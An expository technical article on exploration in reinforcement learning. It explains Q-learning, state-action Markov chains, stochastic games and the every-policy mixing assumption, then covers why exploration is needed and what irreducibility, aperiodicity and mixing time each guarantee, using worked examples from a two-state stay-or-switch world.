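# Exploration requirements in reinforcement learning and the assumption that every joint policy mixes

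## Policies and the Markov chains they produce

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trying actions and revising its behaviour according to the rewards it receives. It starts without a description of its environment or a list of correct answers. Researchers study when such an agent will arrive at the best available behaviour and how much experience it needs to get there. The agent gathers evidence only about the situations it enters and the actions it tries in them, so a proof that a learning method works has to guarantee that every situation and action that matters comes up often enough for the agent to learn about it. Many proofs get this guarantee by assuming that the agent will reach every situation however it behaves.

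### One agent in a changing state

The standard model of such an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a probability $p(s'|s,a)$ that the next state is $s'$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

A small MDP, the stay-or-switch world, can illustrate most of what follows. It has two states, left and right, and two actions. Stay always keeps the agent where it is, and switch always moves it to the other state. A step that begins in right gives a reward of 1, and a step that begins in left gives 0. This is a simplified version of an MDP that Nanda and Chen (2025) built for their simulations in *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies*. Theirs has twenty states in a ring and ten actions,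 nine of which leave the agent in place while the tenth moves it one state along.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability $\pi(a|s)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$. This section uses one policy for the small world, the wandering policy, as a running example. In left, it stays with probability 0.6 and switches with probability 0.4. In right, it stays with probability 0.8 and switches with probability 0.2.

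To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole stream of rewards. The usual choice is to discount: a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted total from that state onward. The Q-function is slightly finer, since it also fixes the first action:

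$$Q^\pi(s,a)=R(s,a)+\sum_{k\geq1}\gamma^{k}\,\mathbb E_\pi\big[R(S_k,A_k)\mid (S_0,A_0)=(s,a)\big].$$

$Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the agent's expected discounted return if it takes $a$ now, even if $\pi$ would choose a different action, and follows $\pi$ from then on. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the wandering policy has a value of about 5.6 from left and 7.2 from right. Switching out of left and then staying in right forever has a value of 9 from left and 10 from right, the highest any policy can achieve.

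In larger problems nobody can spot the answer, and the Bellman optimality equation takes the place of inspection. Write $Q^*$ for the Q-function of an optimal policy, and $V^*(s)=\max_a Q^*(s,a)$ for the worth of the best action in state $s$. Then

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,V^*(s').$$

The equation requires the value of an action to equal its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in whatever state comes next. For any finite MDP with $\gamma<1$, it has exactly one solution. An agent that knows this solution can act optimally by picking the action with the highest value in each state. In the stay-or-switch world, the solution is a table of four numbers.

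| | stay | switch |
|---|---|---|
| left | 8.1 | 9 |
| right | 10 | 9.1 |

The entry for staying in left, for example, is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, because staying earns no immediate reward and left is worth 9 to an agent that acts well afterwards.

### Q-learning corrects one entry at a time

If the agent knew $p$ and $R$, it could start from any table of guesses and repeatedly apply the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to all entries at once. Each sweep would multiply the largest error by at most $\gamma$. Q-learning is a method for agents that do not know $p$ or $R$ and observe one transition at a time. Watkins proposed it in 1989, and *Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) gave a detailed proof that it converges to $Q^*$ under suitable conditions.

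At step $k$ the agent is in state $S_k$, takes action $A_k$, receives the reward and observes the next state $S_{k+1}$. From these it forms a fresh estimate of what the action was worth, $Y_k = R(S_k,A_k)+\gamma\max_b Q_k(S_{k+1},b)$, and moves the old entry towards it:

$$Q_{k+1}(S_k,A_k) = Q_k(S_k,A_k) + \alpha\left[Y_k - Q_k(S_k,A_k)\right].$$

The new estimate combines the observed reward with the table's current value for the next state, and the bracketed term is the difference between that estimate and the old entry. The step size $\alpha$ sets the fraction of this difference that the agent adds to the old entry. For every other state-action pair, $Q_{k+1}(s,a)=Q_k(s,a)$.

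That last clause is the source of the exploration problem. Suppose the agent starts in right with a table of zeros and a step size of one half. It stays, collects 1, and raises the entry for (right, stay) to 0.5. Next it switches to left, collects another 1, and raises the entry for (right, switch) to 0.5. If it then switches back, the reward is zero, but the highest entry for right is already 0.5, so the entry for (left, switch) rises to half of 0.9 times 0.5, or 0.225. The reward collected in right now affects the value of an action in left. The entry for (left, stay) will remain at zero until the agent stays in left.

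Actor-critic methods keep an explicit policy (the actor) and a table of estimated Q-values (the critic), and adjust both as they go. In *Achieving $\epsilon^{-2}$ Sample Complexity for Single-Loop Actor-Critic under Minimal Assumptions*, Hamza and Chen (2026) analyse a version whose critic, like Q-learning, corrects only the entry for the state-action pair the agent has just visited. In methods that update this way, how well the agent learns an entry depends on how often it visits the corresponding pair.

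### From a policy to a chain

Once a policy is fixed, how often the agent passes through each state becomes a question about a Markov chain, a random sequence in which the next item depends only on the present one. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, describe the reduction: fixing the policy removes the choice of action from the MDP and leaves a chain over states with rewards attached. Its transition probabilities come from averaging over the actions that the policy might take,

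$$P_\pi(s'|s)=\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,p(s'|s,a).$$

This is the state chain. For the wandering policy, with left first and right second, its matrix is

$$P_\pi=\begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.4\\ 0.2 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row gives the probabilities of the next state from one current state. In the top row, the current state is left, and the agent stays there with probability 0.6 or moves to right with probability 0.4. In the long run, the agent spends one third of its time in left and two thirds in right. These shares are called the chain's stationary distribution because the matrix leaves them unchanged. If the agent is in left with probability one third now, it will also be in left with probability one third at the next step.

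The state chain leaves out the actions, and Q-learning keeps its records by state and action together. In the stay-or-switch world an observer could work out each action from the movement of the state, but that is a quirk of the example. In Nanda and Chen's ring, nine different actions all leave the agent where it was, and the sequence of states does not show which of them it took. The remedy is to record the action alongside each state and treat the pair as the item in the sequence. The result is the state-action chain, which moves from $(s,a)$ to $(s',a')$ with probability

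$$\bar P_\pi\big((s,a),(s',a')\big)=p(s'|s,a)\,\pi(a'|s').$$

The first factor comes from the environment, which responds to $(s,a)$ with a new state, and the second comes from the policy, which picks an action in that state. For the wandering policy, the four state-action pairs give a 4-by-4 matrix, with a row for each current pair and a column for each next pair.

| | left, stay | left, switch | right, stay | right, switch |
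|---|---|---|---|---|
| left, stay | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| left, switch | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| right, stay | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| right, switch | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The second row describes an agent that switches in left. The agent always lands in right, so the two pairs that involve left get probability zero. In right, the policy stays with probability 0.8 and switches with probability 0.2. The third row is identical because staying in right also leads to right, and the policy's choice there doesn't depend on how the agent arrived.

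The long-run share of each state-action pair is the state's share of time multiplied by the probability of the action in that state. The agent spends a third of its time in left and switches on 40% of those steps, so (left, switch) takes up about 13% of all steps. The pair (left, stay) takes up 20%, (right, stay) about 53% and (right, switch) the remaining 13%. A Q-learner that follows the wandering policy updates its four entries at these same rates.

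### Several agents

A stochastic game, also called a Markov game, extends the MDP to several agents. Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953) introduced the model for play that was certain to end eventually. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* studied play that never ends, which is the case where long-run visits make sense.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, use a general definition of a stochastic game in which $n$ agents share one state. At each step every agent chooses an action, and these form a joint action $a=(a^1,\dots,a^n)$. The state and joint action determine each agent's reward $r^i(s,a)$ and the probability $p(s'|s,a)$ of the next state. A joint policy $\pi=(\pi^1,\dots,\pi^n)$ consists of one policy for each agent. The agents randomize independently, as Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2022) specify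 in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games*, so the probability of a joint action is the product of the probabilities of the agents' individual actions.

The rest of the construction is the same as before. Fixing the whole joint policy turns the game into a state chain, and recording the joint action as well gives a state-action chain. But each agent $i$ chooses only its own policy $\pi^i$. As Deng and colleagues also show, if the other agents hold their policies fixed, the transitions that agent $i$ faces depend only on the state and its own action. Agent $i$ then faces an ordinary MDP whose transition probabilities incorporate the other agents' policies.

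In a two-agent version of the stay-or-switch world, the chain the first agent faces depends on the second agent's policy, even though the first agent's options stay the same. Each agent chooses stay or switch, and the state changes only when exactly one of them chooses switch. If the second agent always stays, the first faces the original world. If the second agent always switches, the first agent changes the state by choosing stay and keeps it the same by choosing switch. If the second agent chooses by tossing a fair coin at every step, the state changes with probability one half whatever the first agent does.

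*Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (Sayin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that observe the state, their own actions and their own rewards, and that may not know that an opponent exists.

### A chain whose rules keep moving

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed policy, and some learners do collect data with one. The Q-learning update uses the estimated value of the best next action, whichever action the agent takes next. The agent can therefore collect data with one policy, called the behaviour policy, while it learns the values of a better one. If the behaviour policy never changes, the state-action chain above describes the agent's experience exactly.

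In practice the behaviour policy usually changes, since an agent wants to use what it has learned. Nanda and Chen analyse a typical scheme, which computes the policy afresh from the current table at every step:

$$\pi_k(a|s)=\frac{\epsilon}{|\mathcal A|}+(1-\epsilon)\,\frac{e^{Q_k(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q_k(s,b)/\tau}}.$$

Here $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions. The first term spreads a small probability $\epsilon$ evenly over them. The second, a softmax, favours actions with high estimated values, more sharply as the temperature $\tau$ falls. The transition probability between state-action pairs at step $k$ is now $p(s'|s,a)\,\pi_k(a'|s')$. Only the policy's factor changes with $k$, and because it does, the chain is called time-inhomogeneous.

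The movement can be large. Take $\epsilon=\tau=0.1$, one of the settings in Nanda and Chen's simulations, and apply it to the stay-or-switch world. With a table of zeros the agent chooses each action half the time, and every entry of the state matrix is 0.5. Once the table is close to $Q^*$, the agent picks the better action about 95% of the time in either state, and the matrix is close to

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.05 & 0.95\\ 0.05 & 0.95\end{pmatrix}.$$

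If the agent kept to the first policy, (left, stay) would come up once in four steps, compared with about once in 400 under the second. In between, the policy depends on the table, and the table depends on the agent's whole history, including early luck, so nobody can list in advance the matrices that a given run will pass through.

When several agents learn at once, the transition probabilities each agent faces also change because the others are revising their policies. This happens even when the agent keeps its own policy fixed. Sayin and colleagues regard this non-stationarity as the central difficulty of learning without a coordinator.

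### The every-policy assumption

Standard results about Markov chains concern a chain with fixed transition rules, but a learner's chain changes as its policy changes. Proofs about learners therefore often make an assumption about every chain that could arise. In Nanda and Chen's version, every fixed policy produces a state chain that is irreducible (every state can be reached from every other) and aperiodic (returns to a state do not follow a regular cycle). The assumption also includes two bounds that hold for all policies. One is an upper bound on the mixing time, which is the number of steps until the chain is close to its stationary distribution from any start. The other is a positive lower bound on the long-run share of time spent in each state.

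Papers differ in how much of this they assume. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) assumes that the chain is irreducible and aperiodic "for any policy" and mixes at a geometric rate, and calls this assumption common in the field. Hamza and Chen don't make the assumption, but they also report that much of the work on actor-critic methods relies on it, or on a version limited to the policies the algorithm generates. *Auto-exploration for online reinforcement learning* (2025) notes the same two versions in earlier work.

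In games, the assumption covers every joint policy. It predates modern reinforcement learning. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Stochastic game* describes proofs that optimal strategies exist in games with long-run average payoffs, under the hypothesis that any stationary strategies produce an ergodic chain. In more recent applied work, *Scalable Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Wireless Networks* (2021) assumes that the chain is irreducible and aperiodic under any set of policies the agents might adopt. *Can We Find Nash Equilibria at a Linear Rate in Markov Games?* (2023) makes a stronger assumption for the case where no simulator is available to draw samples from. It assumes that there is a fixed number of steps within which any pair of policies visits every state at least once, from any starting point. Read literally, this excludes even a chain that goes left or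 right on a fair coin toss at every step, since a run of identical tosses can be longer than any fixed number of steps.

All these versions concern states. Whether the agent also tries every action in each state still depends on its policy, and schemes like Nanda and Chen's ensure this directly through $\epsilon$. The every-policy assumption is meant to ensure that a learner keeps returning to every state often enough to correct its table, whichever policies it and any agents learning beside it use during learning.

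## Why an optimal policy cannot be learned without exploration

Convergence proofs need assumptions about coverage because a learner cannot work out the value of an action it has never taken. This is true of every method that learns from data, not just Q-learning.

### Two worlds that produce the same data

Consider two MDPs, each with a single state and two actions, A and B. Action A always gives a reward of 1 in both. Action B always gives a reward of 2 in the first MDP and 0 in the second, so the optimal policy is to always choose B in the first and A in the second. An agent that has only ever chosen A has received a reward of 1 every time in either MDP, so it cannot determine from its experience which one it is in.

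The same argument works for any two MDPs that have identical rewards and transition probabilities everywhere except at one state-action pair. The probability of a history is the product of the probabilities with which the learner chose each action, given what it had seen so far, and the probabilities with which the environment responded. If the history does not include the pair where the MDPs differ, every factor is the same in both.

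Let $q$ be the probability that the learner has not tried the pair by the time it settles on a policy. Then $q$ is the same in both MDPs, and so is the probability that the learner settles on any given policy without having tried the pair. If no policy is optimal in both MDPs, each of these policies is suboptimal in at least one. The learner's two failure probabilities therefore add up to at least $q$, so in one of the MDPs it fails with probability at least $q/2$. A learner that never tries the pair has $q=1$, so it cannot guarantee a success probability above $1/2$ in both MDPs.

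The argument holds only if the agent cannot rule out either MDP, so prior knowledge can sometimes replace a visit. For example, if the agent knows that no reward exceeds 1, it knows that B cannot be better than A and has no reason to try B.

### A greedy learner and an exploring one

Suppose the agent is in the generous world with a discount factor of 0.9, and runs Q-learning from a table of zeros with a step size of one half. It is greedy, so it always takes the action with the highest entry. The two entries start equal, and the agent happens to try A first. The entry for A rises to 0.5 while the entry for B stays at zero, so the agent keeps choosing A. Each update turns an entry of $x$ into $0.5+0.95x$, which climbs towards 10, the value of choosing A forever, since $1/(1-0.9)=10$. Choosing B forever is worth 20, but the agent never learns this because it never tries B.

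Because the greedy learner never tries B, its entry for A is also wrong. The optimal value of A is $1+0.9\times 20=19$, because an agent can take A once and then switch to B. The greedy learner's entry stops at 10 because its estimate of future reward leaves out B. An error at a pair the agent never visits can therefore spread to a pair it visits at every step.

Suppose the agent now explores by picking one of the two actions at random on 10% of steps. While A has the higher entry, the agent picks B with probability $0.1\times\tfrac12=0.05$ per step, so the expected wait for B is 20 steps. If the entry for A has settled near 10, the first try of B produces an estimate of $2+0.9\times10=11$ and moves B's entry halfway there, to 5.5. The next three tries raise it to 8.25, 9.6 and 10.3, so B overtakes A on the fourth try, which takes 80 steps on average. From then on the agent mostly chooses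 B, and the table approaches the correct values of 19 and 20.

Setting both entries high at the start can also make a greedy agent try B, without random exploration. If both start at 30, which is more than either action can deliver, the agent chooses A, A's entry drops to 29, and the agent then chooses B. Both entries fall together until B's approaches 20 and A's stops somewhere between 19.5 and 20. After that, the agent always chooses B, the better action.

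This trick can fail when rewards are random. Suppose B gives a reward of 0 or 4 with equal probability, so its average is still 2. Each zero lowers B's entry by 5%, and fourteen in a row lower it from 20 to below 10. A's entry can never fall below 10, so the agent then never chooses B again. With a fixed step size, a long enough run of zeros is certain to occur eventually.

Greedy learning has still worked in practice. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, credit it with the best backgammon program of the time and with leading systems for elevator control and space shuttle scheduling. In backgammon, the dice lead to varied positions whatever the players choose, which provides some exploration. But Singh and colleagues warn that greedy Q-learning does not converge to an optimal solution in general, because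 nothing makes it keep exploring.

### The classical conditions for Q-learning

Watkins and Dayan's convergence theorem concerns a table with one entry per state-action pair, bounded rewards and step sizes between 0 and 1. Write $\alpha_i(s,a)$ for the step size on the $i$-th visit to the pair $(s,a)$. The theorem requires, for every pair,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\alpha_i(s,a)=\infty,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\alpha_i(s,a)^2<\infty.$$

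The table then converges to $Q^*$ with probability 1. The condition on the plain sum removes the influence of the initial guess. After $n$ visits, that guess has a weight of $(1-\alpha_1)(1-\alpha_2)\cdots(1-\alpha_n)$ in the entry, and this product shrinks to zero only if the step sizes add up to infinity. The condition on the squares makes the steps shrink fast enough for random variation in rewards and next states to average out. Step sizes of $1/(i+1)$ satisfy both conditions. A fixed step size of one half violates the condition on the squares, and it worked for the exploring agent above only because that agent's rewards were not random.

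If the learning rates for each state-action pair must sum to infinity, the agent has to keep visiting every pair. If it visits a pair a thousand times and then never again, the sum has only a thousand terms, each below 1, so it is finite. Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh, in *Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, state their conditions this way, without a separate requirement about visits. They also assume that rewards have bounded variance, rather than that the rewards themselves are bounded.

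Watkins and Dayan's theorem treats each transition as a separate episode, so a transition need not begin in the state where the previous one ended. A real agent has less freedom, because what it tries next depends on where it is and what it has learned. Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, pointed out that the earlier proof implicitly assumed step sizes fixed in advance, which rules out an agent that uses its experience to decide how to explore. His own proof allows such an agent. It also does not require state-action pairs to have well-defined long-run visit frequencies, as a proof by the averaging methods of the time would have, so visits to a pair can become increasingly rare as long as they never stop.

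These theorems for discounted problems take the infinitely many visits as given, without assuming that any chain is irreducible or mixes. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, complain that the convergence result for Q-learning comes with no strategy for achieving the exploration it requires.

### Exploring for ever while becoming greedy

An agent that explores on 10% of steps forever learns the correct table, but it still chooses A on one step in twenty, so its behaviour is worth 19.5 when 20 is possible. Singh and colleagues describe a class of policies that avoid this loss, called "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration". Such a policy tries every action infinitely often in every state that it visits infinitely often, and its choices become greedy in the limit. With Q-learning, both the table and the agent's behaviour then converge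 to the optimum, provided that the usual step-size conditions hold and every state keeps recurring.

The two requirements are in tension, so the rate at which exploration fades matters. Singh and colleagues prove that it is enough to explore with probability $c/n$ on the $n$-th visit to a state, where $c$ is between 0 and 1. These probabilities shrink to zero, but their sum is infinite. An extension of the Borel–Cantelli lemma, a standard result in probability, then guarantees that each action is tried infinitely often, even though the chance of each try depends on what happened before. The table below gives the expected number of tries of B in the two-action world under three schedules, for as long as A has the higher entry.

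| Chance of exploring on visit $n$ | Tries of B in a million steps | Tries of B in all | Greedy in the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50,000 | unlimited | no |
| $0.9/n$ | 6.5 | unlimited | yes |
| $0.9/n^2$ | 0.74 | 0.74 | yes |

With the fastest-fading schedule, the agent has a 41% chance of never trying B. The middle schedule satisfies the theorem, but the agent tries B only six or seven times in a million steps, so a guarantee about the limit implies little about any practical length of time.

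An agent that keeps trying every action in the states it keeps visiting may still not reach every state. Singh and colleagues therefore assume that every state can be reached from every other by some choice of actions. Under this assumption, the agent visits every state infinitely often. Suppose instead that it visited only some states infinitely often. Some action in one of those states would lead outside the group with positive probability. The agent would take that action infinitely often, so it would leave the group infinitely often. Since there are finitely many states, it would visit some outside state infinitely often, which contradicts the supposition.

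Fading exploration is even more important for SARSA, a relative of Q-learning whose updates use the value of the action the agent takes next instead of the highest value available. SARSA therefore learns the value of its own behaviour, including its exploration. Singh and colleagues give a three-state example in which exploration changes the best choice. Without exploration, moving right from the middle state has a value of 75.8 and moving left has a value of 74.9. If the agent explores half the time, it takes a bad action in the state to the right often enough that moving left becomes slightly better, at 58.8 against 58.6.

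### When part of the environment is out of reach

An agent can reach only the states its actions lead to, however long it explores. Nanda and Chen show the consequence with an example in which every state has a single action and a reward of 1. The discount factor is 0, so every state has a true value of 1. Each visit to a state moves its table entry towards 1 and leaves the other entries unchanged. Their Proposition 3.7 states that if the chain is not irreducible, then for any step sizes there is a starting table whose largest error stays above some fixed positive number forever, with probability 1.

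A finite chain that is not irreducible contains a closed set, which is a group of some but not all of its states that the chain never leaves once it enters. If the agent starts in the closed set and a state outside it has a wrong initial entry, the agent never visits that state, so the entry stays wrong.

Some chains of this kind have transient states, to which the agent returns only finitely many times. If state left always leads to state right, and right always leads back to itself, left is transient. Other chains split into several closed classes, and an agent that enters one cannot leave it. If left and right each lead only to themselves, neither is transient, but an agent that starts in one never reaches the other. Nanda and Chen's informal explanation mentions only transient states, but their proof covers both cases because each has a closed set that excludes at least one state.

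More exploration can't fix this, because the agent has no other action to try. Hamza and Chen extend the point to environments where the agent can choose between actions: if no policy makes the state chain irreducible, no algorithm can visit every state infinitely often in a single run. Some simulators avoid the problem by letting the experimenter reset the agent to any state, and Watkins and Dayan's theorem would apply to the resulting data.

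The proposition, however, is only about the table. With one action per state, every policy is optimal, so the agent in the example behaves optimally even though its table never becomes correct. Nanda and Chen acknowledge this and present the result as showing what Q-learning needs to converge, not what an agent needs to find an optimal policy.

### Does the agent have to visit every pair?

Watkins and Dayan concede that visiting every state-action pair infinitely often may seem a strong condition, but they claim that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one. This is plausible if an optimal policy must be optimal from every state, which is how they define it. Wherever there is a choice of actions, the learner could face either of two MDPs that differ only there, and it could not tell them apart without trying the actions in that state.

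An agent that only has to act well from its current state needs less exploration. For example, suppose the stay-or-switch world had a third state, with exits into left but no way in. An agent that starts in left would never see the third state and would lose no reward by knowing nothing about it.

The agent may not need to explore every reachable state either. Suppose it has found an action that gives a reward of 2 at every step, for a value of 20, and it knows that no reward exceeds 2. A door leads to an unexplored region, and going through it gives no reward. The region is worth at most 20 on arrival, or 18 after one step of discounting, so the agent can leave it unexplored. If the best known action gave a reward of only 1 per step, for a value of 10, the agent would have to explore the region. Without a known upper bound on rewards, it would have to explore in either case, because the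 region could always contain something better.

In the states that an optimal policy does visit, the learner has to try every inferior action. *Beyond Value-Function Gaps* (2021) proves this for episodic MDPs (in which play restarts after a fixed number of steps) with normally distributed rewards. Each inferior action in such a state has a "confusing MDP", an alternative much like the one in the two-world argument, which the learner can rule out only by trying that action. The closer the action is to being the best, the more tries this takes and the more reward the learner gives up in total.

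*Towards instance-dependent regret optimality in Episodic MDPs with Posterior Sampling* (2026) makes a similar distinction by defining a state-action pair as optimal if an optimal policy has some chance of visiting it during an episode. When there is only one optimal policy, visits to these pairs add no regret, and the regret comes from visits to the other pairs. The analysis still assumes that every state is reachable.

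An agent can sometimes act optimally without visiting every state-action pair. But it usually can't tell in advance which pairs it can skip, and a theorem that covers every finite MDP can't specify them either. The safe general condition is therefore to require visits to every pair.

### Infinitely often and often enough

The requirement to try actions infinitely often comes from asking for certainty. In the earlier example where B pays 0 or 4 on a coin toss, suppose the agent knows that A pays 1. If it tries B $n$ times and then commits to a choice, the probability that it saw only zeros is $2^{-n}$. This is positive for every $n$, so no fixed number of tries can guarantee the right choice with probability 1.

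Accepting a small risk of error greatly reduces the number of tries needed. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, the chance that B's average after $n$ tries is no better than A's is at most $e^{-n/8}$. Twenty-four tries bring this chance below 5%, and 37 bring it below 1%.

The agent doesn't need an exact table either. Nanda and Chen include a proof that an agent acting greedily on an imperfect table loses at most $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest error in it. With a discount factor of 0.9, that multiplier is 18, so if the largest error is 0.01, the agent loses at most 0.18. Often the loss is zero. In the stay-or-switch world, the better action's value is 0.9 higher in both states, so the agent picks the right actions using any table whose entries are all within 0.45 of the true values.

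Kearns and Singh give a general bound on how many actions are enough to learn a near-optimal policy in discounted problems. With probability at least $1-\delta$, their algorithm halts and outputs a policy whose value, from the state where it halts, is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The number of actions grows at most polynomially in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$, the number of states, the largest reward and $1/(1-\gamma)$. Their first proof assumes that the algorithm is given the optimal values, though not how to achieve them, and they later remove this assumption.

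The guarantee covers only the state where the algorithm halts, and discounting limits how far ahead from there the agent has to look. Kearns and Singh show that rewards more than

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{R_{\max}}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}$$

steps away add at most $\varepsilon$ to the value of any policy, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest expected reward and no expected reward is negative. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards of at most 2 and a tolerance of 0.1, this comes to 53 steps. Anything the agent could not reach within 53 steps makes almost no difference to what it should do now.

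In a world with a single state, an agent that picks B on one step in twenty needs about 480 steps to try it 24 times. With more states, the agent also has to get back to the right state before each try, and how long that takes depends on the Markov chain.

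## What irreducibility, aperiodicity and mixing time each guarantee

Irreducibility ensures that an agent keeps returning to every state. Aperiodicity ensures that the probability that the agent is in a given state settles to a fixed value, and the mixing time measures how long this takes. The assumption that every joint policy mixes includes all of these, but only irreducibility is needed for the agent to keep visiting every state.

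### Irreducibility

Let $P^k(s,s')$ be the probability that a chain in state $s$ will be in state $s'$ after $k$ steps. The chain is irreducible if, for every pair of states $s$ and $s'$, some $k$ makes $P^k(s,s')$ positive. This depends only on which transitions are possible, so a transition with probability one in a million counts as much as one with probability one half.

Irreducibility alone guarantees that a finite chain visits every state infinitely often, with probability 1. With $n$ states, the shortest route from one state to another takes at most $n$ steps. Let $c > 0$ be the smallest probability, over all pairs of states, of getting from one to the other within $n$ steps. From any state, the chain misses a given state for the next $n$ steps with probability at most $1-c$, and for the next $mn$ steps with probability at most $(1-c)^m$. So it reaches the state eventually with probability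 1, and the average wait is finite. The same argument applies after each visit, so the chain keeps returning.

If the average time between visits to $s$ is $m(s)$ steps, the chain spends a share $1/m(s)$ of its time there in the long run, whatever its starting state. For example, the wandering policy stays with probability 0.6 in left and 0.8 in right. From left, the agent returns after one step if it stays. If it switches, it needs another five steps on average to leave right. The average return time to left is therefore $1+0.4\times5=3$ steps, so the agent spends one third of its time there in the long run.

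These shares form a stationary distribution $\mu$, which the transition matrix leaves unchanged:

$$\mu(s')=\sum_s \mu(s)P(s,s')\quad\text{for every } s'.$$

An irreducible finite chain has only one stationary distribution, $\mu$. If the starting state has distribution $\mu$, then the chain is in $s$ with probability $\mu(s)$ at every step, so $\mu(s)$ must equal the long-run share of time spent in $s$, which is $1/m(s)$, where $m(s)$ is the expected time to return to $s$. In *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025) derive both the uniqueness of $\mu$ and its positive probability in every state from the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a standard result about matrices without negative entries. They need both facts because their method evaluates policies from a single recorded run.

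A unique stationary distribution need not give every state positive probability. In a chain with two states, left and right, if left always leads to right and right always leads to itself, the only stationary distribution puts probability 1 on right. If each state instead leads only to itself, every distribution is stationary, so uniqueness fails.

### From states to state-action pairs

A Q-learner also needs to try every action in the states it visits. If the state chain is irreducible and the policy gives every action positive probability in every state, then the state-action chain is irreducible as well.

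To prove this, take any two pairs $(s,a)$ and $(s',a')$. Taking action $a$ in $s$ leads to some state $u$. Since the state chain is irreducible, the agent has a positive probability of reaching $s'$ from $u$, unless it is already there. In $s'$, the policy picks $a'$ with positive probability. Multiplying these probabilities gives a positive probability of getting from the first pair to the second.

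The condition on actions is also necessary, because if the policy never takes $a'$ in $s'$, no pair leads to $(s',a')$. A deterministic policy takes only one action in each state, so it never produces an irreducible state-action chain if any state offers two or more actions. Li and colleagues state the same result as a lemma, without proof.

In Nanda and Chen's ring of twenty states, the policy that always moves to the next state visits every state but tries only 20 of the 200 state-action pairs.

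One could restore irreducibility by deleting the state-action pairs that never occur. Lim and Lee (2023), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning with Experience Replay*, similarly keep only the pairs of successive states that can occur, and prove that the resulting chain is irreducible and aperiodic whenever the state chain is. This works because their learner estimates the value of the policy it follows. A Q-learner compares actions, so it also needs correct values for the deleted state-action pairs.

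### Aperiodicity

The period of a state $s$ is the greatest common divisor of all integers $k\geq1$ for which $P^k(s,s)>0$. A chain is aperiodic if every state has period 1.

In the stay-or-switch world, the policy that always switches produces an irreducible chain with period 2. An agent that starts in left is there at every even step and in right at every odd step. It spends half its time in each state, but the probability of finding it in left alternates between 1 and 0 forever. In the ring, the policy that always moves on produces a chain with period 20.

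All states in an irreducible chain have the same period, so if the agent has any chance of staying put in even one state, that state has period 1 and the whole chain is aperiodic. For this reason Baumann and colleagues regard aperiodicity as an unrestrictive condition in practice. When every action has positive probability, the chain of state-action pairs has the same period as the chain of states, because each loop of states corresponds to a loop of state-action pairs of the same length.

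If a finite chain is both irreducible and aperiodic, then $P^k(s,s')$ approaches $\mu(s')$ as $k$ grows, for every starting state $s$. The probability that the agent is in a given state at a particular late step is then close to the long-run fraction of time it spends there. A proof can therefore treat observations taken far apart in time as nearly independent.

### Distance and mixing time

To say how fast the probabilities settle, one needs a distance between distributions. The usual choice is the total-variation distance,

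$$d_{TV}(\nu,\mu)=\max_{A}|\nu(A)-\mu(A)|=\tfrac12\sum_s|\nu(s)-\mu(s)|,$$

where $A$ ranges over all sets of states. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. With two states, it is just the difference between the two probabilities of left.

Let $d(k)$ be the distance between the chain's distribution after $k$ steps and the stationary distribution, from the worst starting state. For an irreducible and aperiodic finite chain, there are constants $C>0$ and $\rho<1$ such that

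$$d(k)=\max_s d_{TV}\big(P^k(s,\cdot),\mu\big)\leq C\rho^k.$$

This geometric bound holds because, for some number of steps $r$, every entry of $P^r$ is positive, so the agent could be in any state after $r$ steps, wherever it started. There is therefore a $\delta$ between 0 and 1 such that $P^r(s,s')\geq\delta\mu(s')$ for all $s$ and $s'$. Running the chain for $r$ steps is then equivalent to drawing a new state from $\mu$ with probability $\delta$ and from some other distribution otherwise. Once a state has been drawn from $\mu$, the chain's distribution stays at $\mu$. The probability of no draw from $\mu$ in $j$ rounds of $r$ steps is $(1-\delta)^j$, so the distance after $jr$ steps is at most $(1-\delta)^j$.

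For the wandering policy, $r=1$ and $\delta=0.6$. At each step the agent in effect draws a new state from the stationary distribution with probability 0.6, and otherwise stays where it is. From left, the chance of being in left after one step is $0.6\times\tfrac13+0.4=0.6$, which matches the policy's transition probability. The distance after $k$ steps is therefore at most $0.4^k$, and the exact value is two thirds of that.

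The mixing time is the first step at which the distance falls to a chosen level $\eta$:

$$t(\eta)=\min\{k: d(k)\leq\eta\}.$$

Lim and Lee follow a common convention and use $\eta=1/4$ when they do not specify a level. The choice matters little because the distance after $j$ such mixing times is at most $2^{-j}$, so ten mixing times are always enough to bring the distance below 0.001. For the wandering policy, the distance is 0.27 after one step and 0.11 after two, so the mixing time is 2.

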